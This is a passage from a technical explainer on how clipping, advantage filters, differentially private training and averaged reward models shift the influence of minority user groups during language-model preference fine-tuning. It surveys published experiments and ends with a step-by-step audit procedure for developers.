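Only imitation with all examples ever pushes B back up. With reward training, the filter greatly slows B's decline once B is rare, but doesn't reverse it. Whether the filter harms the minority therefore depends on how the developer would have trained the model without it.

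The result also depends on when the developer averages the scores. Suppose each user scores the response they receive, giving 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other. When both responses are equally likely, minority users raise B's logit by 0.025 and majority users lower it by 0.225, again a net change of −0.2. The filter halves both effects, so the minority's share of the signal stays at a tenth. The majority still wins, but the filter no longer discards every example of B.

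*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging itself suppresses minority views. In its example, 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want nuanced caveats, and the averaged reward favours directness for everyone. But averaging doesn't always favour the majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when a reward model has no information about who is judging, it implicitly ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rank.

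Suppose 55 per cent of users rank three responses in the order A, B, C, while 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. Against a randomly chosen alternative, B wins 72.5 per cent of the time, A 55 per cent and C 22.5 per cent. B has the highest average win rate even though most users prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that averaging can leave a majority dissatisfied and erase rare but important preferences.

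A filter can add to the first danger. Suppose these percentages are the rewards and all three responses are equally likely. A, the majority's favourite, then has an advantage of +0.05, and the full gradient on its logit is +0.017. If the filter drops C, A's advantage is below the average for the two remaining responses, so the gradient becomes −0.014 and the update lowers A's logit instead of raising it.

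### How clipping affects an unpopular response

In the original example with two responses, the majority's choice draws the large weights. Suppose training continues on the old batch until A has a probability of 0.9 and B has 0.1. Their weights are then 1.8 and 0.2. If the advantages are still +0.4 and −0.4, the expected gradient on B's logit depends on the clipping rule:

| Rule | Gradient on B's logit |
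|---|---|
| Exact weights | −0.072 |
| Upper cap of 1.2 | −0.060 |
| Weights limited to 0.8–1.2 | −0.168 |
| PPO's mask with the same limits | 0 |

The upper cap slightly protects B by limiting A's influence. PPO's mask removes both responses from the update and stops the push until the next batch. But a minimum weight more than doubles the push, because it gives B four times the weight its current probability warrants.

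Le Roux and colleagues argue that any lower limit above zero on the weights of negative examples eventually damages the model, and their method lets those weights fall to zero. If a developer uses a lower limit, adding an advantage filter can harm B less than the limit alone, as the earlier discussion of A-LoL suggests.

Clipping would work against the minority if B were gaining probability. This could happen if the prompt included a user profile and training had begun to give these users what they wanted. B would then get the large weights, and a cap or mask would slow its increase in probability.

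### Conditions for harm, and how to check them

The cases above lead to different predictions for each operation.

| Operation | Lowers a group's influence | Raises it or softens a push against it | Leaves its share about the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper cap on weights | Its preferred responses gain probability fastest | Other users' preferred responses gain probability fastest | All groups lose the same fraction of their signal |
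| Lower limit on weights | Its preferred responses have negative advantages and are getting rarer | Responses it dislikes have negative advantages and are getting rarer | Few weights fall below the limit |
| PPO's mask | Updates in its favour reach the limits first | Updates against it reach the limits first | Masking removes equal fractions of each group's signal |
| Filter, prompt reveals the group | The baseline is too high for its prompts | The baseline is too low for its prompts | The baseline is accurate and rewards have a similar spread |
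| Filter, prompt hides the group | The alternative is imitating all choices | The alternative is training on averaged rewards with all examples | Each user gives a right-or-wrong score |

To tell these cases apart, developers need records for each example, not just averages for the whole dataset. These records need to include the group that the prompt or rating came from, the reward, the baseline, the old and new probabilities, and whether the example stayed in the update.

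The baseline is the easiest part to check. If it is accurate, new responses to a group's prompts have an average advantage of zero. An average of −0.1 means the baseline is 0.1 too high. If the advantages have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 100 independent responses are enough to estimate this error to within roughly 0.02. For a filter on stored data, the developer should use new responses from the reference model, because the stored ones may actually be better or worse than the model's own.

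Developers can calculate each group's share of the signal with and without the clipping limit. Wu and Xu recommend a similar check on separate slices of a model's traffic, such as long prompts or prompts on medical topics. Developers could also treat user groups as slices. In Wu and Xu's experiments, switching between programs changed the model's most likely next token mainly on prompts where it was nearly undecided, and overall averages tended to hide these changes.

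Developers need individual ratings to detect disagreements between users, since an average approval of 0.1 could mean that a tenth of users love a response or that everyone finds it poor. They can sample many responses to the same prompt before and after training and count how often each group's favourite appears. Training the same starting model with and without the filter, then comparing the results, would separate the filter's effect from that of the averaged reward.

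A group's stored responses may contain more mistakes, so a lower survival rate alone doesn't prove that a filter is unfair. To check, members of the group could rate a random sample of kept and discarded responses without knowing which is which. If they like the discarded ones as much as the kept ones, the filter is removing answers that the group would have wanted the model to learn.

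## Measured effects on minority groups and preferences

None of the clipping experiments described so far compared groups of users. The closest measurements come from *differentially private* training, which limits what a model can learn from any one example, so that outsiders can't work out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each update as follows:

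1. Compute the gradient g of each example separately.
2. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, shorten it to C by multiplying it by C/‖g‖.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the batch size.

A number, ε, describes the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε therefore means more privacy and usually more noise.

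### Capping a gradient and capping a ratio

A ratio cap does nothing at the first update on fresh data, because an importance weight is large only when a response has become more likely since it was sampled. DP-SGD may already be shortening the gradients of unfamiliar examples at that update. A long gradient means that the example would change the model a lot, often because the model predicts it badly.

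Suppose one response has a weight of 1 and a gradient of length 10. With C = 1, DP-SGD cuts its influence to a tenth, but a ratio cap of 2 doesn't change it. Another response has a weight of 5 and a gradient of length 0.2, so its weighted gradient has length 1. DP-SGD doesn't change this response's influence, but the ratio cap reduces it by 60 per cent.

In the earlier formula for a group's share of the training signal, a ratio cap limits only the weight v, while DP-SGD limits the whole product for each example. Experiments with DP-SGD can therefore show what happens when a limit falls mainly on a small group, but not that a ratio cap would fall on the same group.

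Developers also commonly limit the length of the gradient for a whole batch. This shortens the update but leaves each example's share of it unchanged.

### Accuracy losses in small groups

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) compared DP-SGD with ordinary training on several tasks with groups of very different sizes.

| Task | Larger group | Smaller group | Effect of DP-SGD |
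|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from photographs | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces | 500 darker-skinned faces | Larger drop in accuracy for darker-skinned faces |
| Sentiment of tweets | 60,000 in Standard American English | 1,000 in African-American English | Much larger drop for African-American English |
| Type of animal or plant | 20,574 birds | 1,119 ray-finned fish | Little change for large classes, clear drop for smaller ones |
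| Handwritten digits | About 6,000 of each other digit | 500 eights | Twos fell from 99 to 98%, eights from 97 to 77% |

Two of these tests have complications. The darker-skinned faces came from a different collection of photographs, so the groups may have differed in more than skin colour. In the test on tweets, private training worked too poorly at first, so the researchers added an emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the dialect to 90 per cent of the tweets. Group size also didn't explain everything, since the private model classified reptiles well even though they were fairly rare in the nature photographs.

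Xu, Du and Wu (2020) reproduced the result for digits, with very different numbers, in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*. Accuracy fell by 68 percentage points for eights and 7 points for the well-represented digits. They conclude that the length of a group's gradients matters as well as the group's size, so even a large group can lose more accuracy than others if its examples are harder to learn. Ratio caps likewise don't lower a group's share just because the group is small.

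### The part that clipping plays

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested clipping and noise, the two parts of DP-SGD, separately on the digits. Accuracy on eights was 97 per cent with neither, 93 with clipping alone, 93 with noise alone, and 77 with both. If the two losses had added up, accuracy would have been 89 per cent, so 12 points of the 20-point loss came from combining them.

A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights. Their unclipped gradients were long enough to stand out from the noise, but clipping limited each gradient's length to 1, about the size of the noise. Ratio caps in fine-tuning are used without deliberately added noise, so the four-point loss from clipping alone is more relevant to them.

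In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022) attribute most of the harm from clipping to a change in the update's direction. Suppose a batch has 98 common examples with gradients of length 1 pointing east, and two rare ones with gradients of length 10 pointing north. Their sum is 98 east and 20 north. Clipping each gradient to length 1 changes the sum to 98 east and 2 north, so the update almost ignores the rare examples. A larger learning rate wouldn't help, because it would move the model further in the same direction.

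An experiment on digits, without added noise, tested how clipping affects the length and direction of training steps. One model took steps in the correct direction but with the length clipping would have produced. Another took steps in the direction clipping would have produced.

| Error from clipping | Accuracy on twos | Accuracy on eights |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Direction | 96.8% | 84.1% |

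The wrong direction was clearly worse for the rare digit. These figures aren't comparable with those from the researchers' main experiment, where even ordinary training reached only 84.3 per cent on eights.

If direction is the problem, shrinking all gradients by the same factor should help. In the example, dividing each by 10 gives 9.8 east and 2 north, which is shorter but points the right way. Esipova and colleagues used an adaptive version of this scaling in their main experiment. It raised accuracy on eights from 26.3 per cent under DP-SGD to 65.5 per cent, and accuracy on twos from 89.0 to 92.0 per cent. On celebrity photographs, it narrowed the difference in accuracy loss between people with and without glasses from 6.4 to 3.6 points. These runs included noise, so they support the explanation less directly than the test without noise.

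Hard examples may also have long gradients, even if they aren't rare. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that when an image model was fine-tuned, small clipping limits removed the largest share of the gradient from the classes with the lowest accuracy. Larger limits kept more of the gradient and improved accuracy on those classes.

Text in an uncommon dialect may meet the condition for a change of direction. Yang compared the gradients of nine language models on the same problems written in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.35 for the matched pairs but 0.57 for unrelated problems that were both in standard English. The models also predicted dialect text less well, as mentioned earlier, giving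 the average token a probability about 1.75 times lower.

Deleting 15 per cent of the characters from standard text reduced the similarity almost as much, to 0.36, so unfamiliar spelling may account for much of the difference. Yang measured the direction of the gradients but trained no models, and so did not test whether a cap would hurt learning from these texts.

### Re-tests since 2025

Later work suggests the pattern is less universal. Some researchers argued in 2023 that private training needn't widen gaps between groups if developers choose settings such as the learning rate specifically for private training. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tested this in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), using six datasets of census records, exam results, re-arrests and images, with ε = 5.

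With settings carried over from ordinary training, DP-SGD significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups in four of the six datasets. Tuning the settings for DP-SGD always improved overall accuracy, but it narrowed the accuracy gap in only three datasets and removed the extra gap in one. Tuning only the clipping limit didn't reliably help. The method from Esipova and colleagues narrowed the gap in two datasets when both it and DP-SGD were well tuned. On one census dataset, the accuracy gap widened, but the gap in how well the model ranked people did not.

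Theory still gives reasons to expect harm to rare examples. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) derive a much higher test error for the rare part of the data than for the data as a whole, and attribute it to clipping and noise together. But *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026), a study of private image generation, found that small groups sometimes, but not always, lose more quality than others.

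### Private training of language models

The 2019 experiments included a small language model trained on Reddit posts from 80,000 people. The researchers capped each person's total contribution to an update, rather than each example's, so this is the most direct test of limiting a user's influence. The private model predicted the next word correctly about as often as the ordinary one, slightly over 18 per cent of the time.

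The average hid differences between users. People who used 500 to 1,000 different words got worse predictions from the private model. People with very small vocabularies got much better predictions, partly because the researchers had replaced their many emojis and symbols with a single placeholder that was easy to predict. For people with large vocabularies, the two models did about equally well. The private model also used a narrower range of words. Because the experiment combined clipping with noise, these effects can't be attributed to either one.

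Recent studies of larger models separate the effects of clipping and noise but don't compare groups of users. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared clipping alone with full DP-SGD, which also adds noise. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would give about 33 per cent.

| Model | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
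|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 63.9% | 32.4% |

Adding the noise clearly and greatly reduced average accuracy, but clipping had a separate effect on rare text. The researchers planted test strings in the training data at different frequencies and checked whether the models would reproduce them. In some models, clipping alone increased the number of times a string had to appear before the model reproduced it. This helps privacy, but the same mechanism could make a model slower to learn an unusual preference that appears only a few times.

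*Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) found a similar division in a smaller model trained to classify film reviews. Adding noise raised the validation loss at every checkpoint under each of four clipping settings. The increase was largest early in training and then shrank. The experiment does not establish how much clipping contributes to differences in final performance.

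Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) studied stereotypes in privately fine-tuned models in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*. According to *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026), that study found that private fine-tuning can make stereotyped output more common because examples that contradict the stereotype lose influence. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu found a partly opposite result for VaultGemma-1B, which its developers trained with DP-SGD from the start, with ε = 2.

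On one set of sentence pairs that differ mainly in whether they express a stereotype, VaultGemma assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence 58 per cent of the time, compared with 63 and 64 per cent for two ordinary Gemma models. On a test of assumptions about gender and jobs, the figures were 50, 59 and 62 per cent. Results were mixed when the models wrote text freely. On classification and multiple-choice questions, the models often did little better than guessing, so those results are weak evidence about bias.

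The Gemma models differ from VaultGemma in more than privacy. VaultGemma may also repeat fewer stereotypes because it has learned less. When a passage stated the answer to a multiple-choice question, VaultGemma answered correctly 31 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with 45 to 50 per cent for the larger of the two ordinary models. A model that expresses fewer stereotypes about a group also doesn't necessarily give members of that group better answers.

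### Groups that share one reward model

People with minority preferences can also lose out before any clipping or filtering. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred short answers, another long ones, and the third technical answers of medium length. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts and followed their group's preference 80 to 85 per cent of the time.

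The researchers first trained one reward model on all the comparisons. Their alternative, PA-RLHF, sorts raters into three clusters by the answers they chose and trains a separate reward model for each cluster. The table shows how often each version's predictions matched the choices of raters left out of training.

| Group | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
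| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The table uses the researchers' labels, but the groups were the same size, so the experiment doesn't show how being small affects a group. It does show that a single model can't satisfy people with opposite preferences, which may be why the shared model did slightly worse overall than a coin toss.

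The improvement in overall accuracy is large, but the narrowing of the gap is uncertain. The test set came from a quarter of the raters and has about 240 comparisons, or roughly 80 per group. Each group's accuracy has a standard error of about 5.6 points. The gap shrank by 6.3 points, which is less than the standard error of about 8 points for a difference between two groups. The gap also reversed, with the "majority" going from the best result to the worst.

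Gopinadh and colleagues used simple reward models and never trained a language model with them. Their setup had no importance weights to clip and no filter, so the whole effect came from fitting one reward model to conflicting preferences. This result isn't evidence against clipping or dropping examples.

### Judging one group by everyone's rewards

Pooling rewards across users can also distort the advantage. Wang and colleagues give the example of a majority whose responses earn an average reward of 0.8 and a minority whose responses average 0.3. If 90 per cent of responses go to the majority, the pooled average is 0.75. A response to a minority user that earns 0.5 should have an advantage of +0.2, because it is well above the minority average. Measured against the pooled average, its advantage is −0.25, so an advantage filter would discard it.

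The illustration doesn't fit GRPO as Wang and colleagues define it, however. Their version already compares several responses to the same user and prompt. Their alternative, Personalized GRPO, uses the mean and standard deviation of all past rewards in the user's preference group. They show that the two advantages are related by

personalised advantage = (s/S) · (GRPO advantage) + (m − M)/S

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation for the current prompt, and M and S are those of the preference group. The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change which response training favours. On average, the main change is therefore in how much each prompt counts.

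Wang and colleagues argue that the personalised method evens out the influence of different groups. In their example, responses for three groups succeed 90, 10 and 50 per cent of the time. Under GRPO, the average size of the advantage is 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, so the third group has the most influence. But if every prompt in a group has the same success rate, the group's mean reward and standard deviation equal each prompt's, and the personalised method gives the same three values. The method can change the balance only if success rates vary within groups.

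The best evidence for Personalized GRPO is its results on film ratings from about 6,000 real people. The researchers sorted these people into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pick the film each person watched next. The table compares the method with three alternatives. Two of these are stratified GRPO, which calculates separate averages for each cluster within a batch, and variational preference learning, which infers each user's hidden preferences.

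| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Stratified GRPO | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalized GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Personalized GRPO raised accuracy by 3.8 points but closed less than a tenth of the gap. Variational preference learning was almost as accurate on average, but its gap was twice as large, which is a good reason not to judge such methods by averages alone. The benefit disappeared when people were assigned to clusters at random.

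The method also did well on writing tasks, where a language-model judge preferred its book reviews and music descriptions to GRPO's in every cluster. Some of these clusters were crude. The researchers had no user profiles for the book reviews, so they grouped the examples by star rating.

The gap in the table is between the best and worst clusters, and the worst cluster may not be the smallest. GRPO and Personalized GRPO used the same clipping rule, so the improvement comes from the change in how advantages are calculated.

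### Reward models and dialect

A reward threshold would remove more examples from one group if the reward model scored that group's responses lower than others of the same quality. The evidence on dialect is mixed. Mire and colleagues used automatic rules to translate 1,843 comparisons into African American Language and tested 17 reward models on both versions. All 17 matched the original preferences less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. A filter based on such a model would make more mistakes on African American Language even if it removed the same share of responses in both dialects.

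All 17 reward models also scored the translated replies lower than the originals. But on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, nine models scored African American Language significantly higher, six scored mainstream English higher, and two showed no clear difference. Neither test is ideal, because automatic translation can produce unnatural sentences and the human-written texts were mostly tweets, which the models had to score without a prompt.

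The share of good dialect replies that a filter removes depends heavily on the size of the scoring penalty. If scores follow a normal distribution and a threshold removes a third of mainstream replies, it removes 53 per cent of equally good dialect replies when they score half a standard deviation lower, and 35 per cent when they score a twentieth of a standard deviation lower.

Yang tested ten reward models by changing the dialect of the question while keeping the answer the same. On average, the models scored answers to programming problems higher when the question was in standard English, but scored answers to logic and planning problems slightly higher when the question was in dialect. All the differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Subtracting an accurate baseline for each prompt would remove this kind of bias, because the bias affects every answer to the question.

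Mire and colleagues cite earlier research in which automatic systems were more likely to label tweets in African American Language as offensive. If developers use such a system as a safety filter for training data, they may remove harmless examples in the dialect.

### Missing counts of removed examples

None of the fine-tuning studies described so far counts how many examples a reward threshold, quality filter or agreement filter removes from each group of users. The dialect studies measure only scores, which can suggest where a filter might do harm.

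Agreement filters, which keep an example only if several raters make the same choice, can remove a minority preference without any bias in the reward model. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer answer A, 10 per cent prefer B, and a developer keeps a comparison only if three randomly chosen raters agree. All three choose A 72.9 per cent of the time and B 0.1 per cent of the time. The filter keeps 73 per cent of comparisons, but the share of choices for B falls from 10 per cent to 0.14 per cent, even if every rater answers carefully.

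## Training rules that protect small groups

Discarding data can also make a training set more representative. Sana and colleagues trained a model on a tenth of their data, and it ranked above a model trained on all of it. They selected that tenth based on who the raters were rather than how well the responses scored.

### A panel drawn by lottery

Democratic Preference Optimization is a training method that borrows from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lottery so that the assembly resembles the public. The data came from PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographics along with their preferences. After cleaning, the data included 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people in several countries.

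The researchers set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. A category with a target of 20 per cent could make up 18 to 22 per cent of the panel. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 members. Because many panels could meet the quotas, an algorithm set up a lottery that made the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

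The *hard panel* scheme draws one panel of raters and trains only on its members' 5,737 comparisons. The *soft panel* scheme keeps all raters and weights each by their chance of being selected for the panel. In both schemes, a rater who made 80 comparisons counts no more than an otherwise similar rater who made 10.

Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of US adults but only 56 of the 1,394 raters. It gets 29 of the panel's 145 seats, so each member has a 52 per cent chance of selection, compared with 8.7 per cent for everyone else. Weighting each rater by this chance gives the group 20 per cent of the total weight, which matches its share of the panel. The developers multiply by the chance of selection because it describes the panel they want, whereas a survey weight divides by it to correct for how the sample was drawn.

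The two schemes have the same training objective on average. If p is a rater's chance of selection and L the average loss on that rater's comparisons, then

average over panels of (1/145) Σ L over panel members = (1/145) Σ p · L over all raters

because each rater is on the panel with probability p. The right-hand side is the soft panel's objective.

### Why the panel ranked first

GPT-5.2 judged the models against a constitution of 75 clauses, based on rules that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. It wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The table shows how many of the other four models each one beat on average. The last column follows from the size of each dataset, since every fine-tuned model received the same number of updates.

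| Training data | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 | 20 |
| PRISM's own US sample, 230 raters | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 | 12 |
| Soft panel | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 | 2 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 | 2 |
| No fine-tuning | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 | – |

With the largest model, the hard panel beat the unweighted data in 61.8 per cent of direct comparisons, while the soft panel did so in 52.0 per cent. Some of the soft panel's small lead may be unrelated to demographics, because people with more comparisons also had more influence in the unweighted version.

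Training objectives that are equal on average can still produce different models, because a single panel can differ a lot from the average one. Sana and colleagues suggest that the hard panel beat PRISM's US sample because the lottery protects people in scarce categories and treats people with the same characteristics alike. The soft panel uses the same lottery, so neither property explains why it did worse than the hard panel.

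Repetition might explain the ranking of the fine-tuned models, which roughly follows the number of passes through the data. The researchers retrained the hard panel and US sample models with fewer updates, so that their parameters moved about as far as the others', and the order stayed the same. But the retraining still took about 12 passes for the panel and seven for the US sample. A model trained for equally long on 145 raters drawn without quotas would help separate the effect of representation from that of repetition, but the comparison doesn't include one.

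The soft panel's weights may also have had less effect than intended, because training divides each batch's weighted loss by the batch's total weight. This would cancel the weight completely in a batch with a single comparison, and it partly cancels the weights in small batches. An update used about 33 comparisons.

The reported confidence intervals come from resampling the judge's rankings, so they don't include the variation from drawing a different panel. That variation is large for small groups. A group with a tenth of the seats has about 14 members. If 30 per cent of the whole group hold some view, the share among 14 randomly chosen members has a standard error of 12 percentage points. The quotas also apply to each characteristic separately, so they don't fix the number of members with a combination of characteristics, such as young Black members.

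One panel can show that training on a small, balanced set of raters is workable and needn't lower average quality, but not that panels generally work better than weighting. It also can't show that small groups get better answers, because the constitution measures agreement with the public as a whole. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US, yet the panel scored higher than the US sample on a US measure, which is another reason to doubt that demographic balance explains the whole result.

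In simulations with PRISM data, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found that the make-up of a jury and the voting rule can change outcomes substantially, especially when jurors disagree. A later version of the panel study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second dataset and finds that the benefit depends on the data. The soft panel is more competitive when drawing a hard panel would discard much better data.

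Sana and colleagues had the option of clipping rater weights but didn't use it in the main soft panel, where they weighted each rater by their unadjusted chance of selection. They report in an appendix that these chances add up to about 145, as they should, but not how unequal they are. Because a chance can't exceed 1 and the average is 0.104, no rater has more than 9.6 times the average weight. The effective sample size must also be at least 145 raters, the same as for the hard panel, so unequal weights alone can't explain why the soft panel ranked lower.

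In the example of the group with 56 raters, clipping the weights at three times the average chance would lower the group's share of the total weight from 20 to 13 per cent.

### Training for the worst-off group

Representative weights give a group with 2 per cent of the population 2 per cent of the influence, which may be too little to change the model. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, ignore population shares and minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest:

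minimise over models: the largest, over groups, of the group's average loss

They apply this to DPO, whose loss on one comparison is −log σ(β · h). Here σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and h is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Their abbreviation for the method is also GRPO, but it has nothing to do with Group Relative Policy Optimization. Each group starts with a weight, and training repeats these steps:

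1. Draw a comparison from the data and calculate its loss.
2. Multiply its group's weight by exp(step size × loss × N/n), where N is the number of comparisons in the data and n the number from that group.
3. Rescale all group weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model, multiplying the comparison's gradient by the group's weight and by N/n.

The factor N/n makes up for how rarely a small group's comparisons come up. Groups with persistently high losses gain weight, whatever their size.

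The researchers first tested the method on two artificial groups with 300 comparisons in total. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size worked almost as well as the robust method. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, these weights had no effect, while the robust method lowered the worst group's loss. In some versions, GR-IPO, a variant with a squared loss, overfitted and chose worse actions than its ordinary counterpart despite having a lower worst-group loss.

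The researchers then trained a 2-billion-parameter model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. The two groups whose training weight increased weren't the smallest. They were Egypt and Japan, if the researchers numbered the countries in the order they listed them. Japan had the most data.

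The experiment protected countries but not minorities within them. For each question, the preferred response was the most common answer in the country, so an answer that 45 per cent of people chose could count as wrong. The prompt also named the country, which let the model give different answers to different groups. The method therefore doesn't solve the earlier problem of two users who send the same prompt and want different things.

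Its main weakness is that bad labels can also cause a high loss. Suppose 30 per cent of one group's labels are random errors, compared with 5 per cent of another's. Even the best possible model would have an average loss of 0.61 on the first group and 0.20 on the second. With the step size of 0.5 from the artificial experiments, about 20 updates at these losses would raise the first group's weight from 50 to 98 per cent. The second group's loss could triple without changing the objective, because it would still be lower than the first group's.

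If the noisy group is small, the model may memorise its errors. Ramesh and colleagues' bound on the optimisation error also grows as the smallest group shrinks. All else equal, reaching the same bound takes 25 times as many updates when the smallest group has 1 per cent of the data as when it has 25 per cent.

They suggest a compromise that gives each group a weight of

(1 − χ) · fixed weight + χ · robust weight

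With five groups, equal fixed weights and χ = 0.5, no group's share of the total weight can fall below 10 per cent or rise above 60 per cent. This would limit the damage from a noisy group, but the choice of χ is left to future research.

A recent retest found little benefit from group weights alone. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained two small models on preferences about emotional text, which they sorted into six clusters by content. Across ten tests, group weights changed worst-group accuracy by −0.5 to +1.3 percentage points compared with plain DPO. Their full method, which also trains on slightly altered prompts and allows for wrong labels, raised worst-group accuracy by 3.5 to 7.3 points with the smaller model. Altering the prompts accounted for most of that gain. The clusters were groups of texts, not people, so the result is weak evidence about demographic groups.

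The allowance for wrong labels addresses the noise problem more directly. If up to a share ρ of labels may be wrong, the added penalty sets a target of log((1 − ρ)/ρ) for the margin β · h, so training doesn't keep increasing it. The target is 2.2 for ρ = 0.1 and 0.85 for ρ = 0.3. Each group can have its own ρ, so a developer could set a higher one for a group with unreliable labels. But the allowance can't replace missing data. In Jian and Yang's bound, halving the error in the model's parameters takes 16 times as much data from the smallest group.

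### Rules borrowed from surveys

Survey practice suggests several simpler rules. None of the fine-tuning studies described here tests them together with clipping or an advantage filter, so they are proposals.

Developers who use rater weights could set a separate cap for each group, as NAEP does for pupils, and then scale the group's weights back up to their original total. The weight above the cap then goes to other members of the same group, as in the survey example.

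Training could also rescale each group's whole signal to offset what clipping and filtering remove. If they remove 40 per cent of a small group's signal and 10 per cent of everyone else's, multiplying what remains by 1.67 and 1.11 respectively restores the original shares. A single batch may contain only a few examples from the group, so a running average over many batches would give steadier multipliers.

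Scaling up a group's surviving examples to restore the group's total influence has two dangers. If only two of 50 equally strong examples survive, each counts 25 times as much as before, which brings back the noise that clipping was meant to reduce. Limiting the multiplier, perhaps to 3, would help. Scaling also strengthens only the examples that survived. If a filter has removed most replies in a group's dialect, scaling amplifies the remaining replies in mainstream English and could make matters worse.

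An advantage filter could use a different threshold for each group. If new responses to a group's prompts have an average advantage of −0.1, the group's baseline is 0.1 too high, and lowering its threshold by 0.1 corrects the error. In the earlier example with that error, the filter would then keep half of the group's examples instead of 16 per cent. Personalized GRPO has tested group baselines, but without a filter. Keeping the same percentage of examples from every group is riskier, because it retains bad examples if one group's data really are worse.

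With few responses, the correction itself is noisy, so developers could shrink it:

correction = n / (n + k) × average advantage of the group's n new responses

where k is the variance of advantages within groups divided by the variance of the true baseline errors between groups. If the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.05, k is 4. An average of −0.1 then lowers the threshold by 0.05 with four responses and by 0.096 with 100. As in surveys, this over-smooths if small groups differ systematically from large ones. Shrinking toward the average of similar groups, such as related dialects, would be safer than shrinking toward the average of everybody.

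A separate ratio limit for each group seems less promising for token clipping, because limits on how far a token's probability moves already give unlikely tokens more room, regardless of who wrote the prompt.

### An audit, step by step

Whether a group needs any of these rules is an empirical question. A developer could check as follows:

1. Choose the groups and the smallest difference that would matter before looking at any results.
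2. Record each example's group, rater, advantage and importance weight before filtering.
3. Calculate the removal rate for each group, which is the fraction of its examples that the filter discards.
4. Among the remaining examples, calculate the clipped fraction for each group, counting capped and masked tokens separately.
5. Calculate each group's effective sample size and share of the training signal with all the data, after filtering, and after both filtering and clipping.
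6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 during training, as the weights change.
7. Train again from the same starting model with the filter off, and compare the answers each group receives.

The table shows steps 3 to 5 for an invented dataset. All weights are 1 or 3, the cap is 1.8, and advantages and gradients are equally large in both groups.

| | Small group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 9,000 |
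| Removal rate | 60% | 30% |
| Clipped fraction | 25% | 10% |
| Effective sample size, all data | 750 | 7,200 |
| After filtering | 300 | 5,040 |
| After filtering and clipping | 369 | 6,004 |
| Share of signal, all data | 12.2% | 87.8% |
| After filtering | 7.4% | 92.6% |
| After filtering and clipping | 6.6% | 93.4% |

The filter causes most of the small group's loss. Clipping lowers the group's share further but raises its effective sample size from 300 to 369, so the audit needs to track both.

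The uncertainty depends on the number of people as well as the number of examples. PRISM has about 41 comparisons per rater, so 1,000 examples might come from only 25 people. Resampling by person instead of by example gives a more accurate margin of error.

Step 7 needs at least one more run, because turning the filter off also adds data. A third model should train on a set with as many examples removed at random as the filter removes. All three models should receive the same number of updates, and the first and third will then also repeat their data equally often. Repeating the runs with several random seeds would show how much results vary by chance. Turning clipping off entirely could make training collapse, so a looser limit is a better comparison for clipping.

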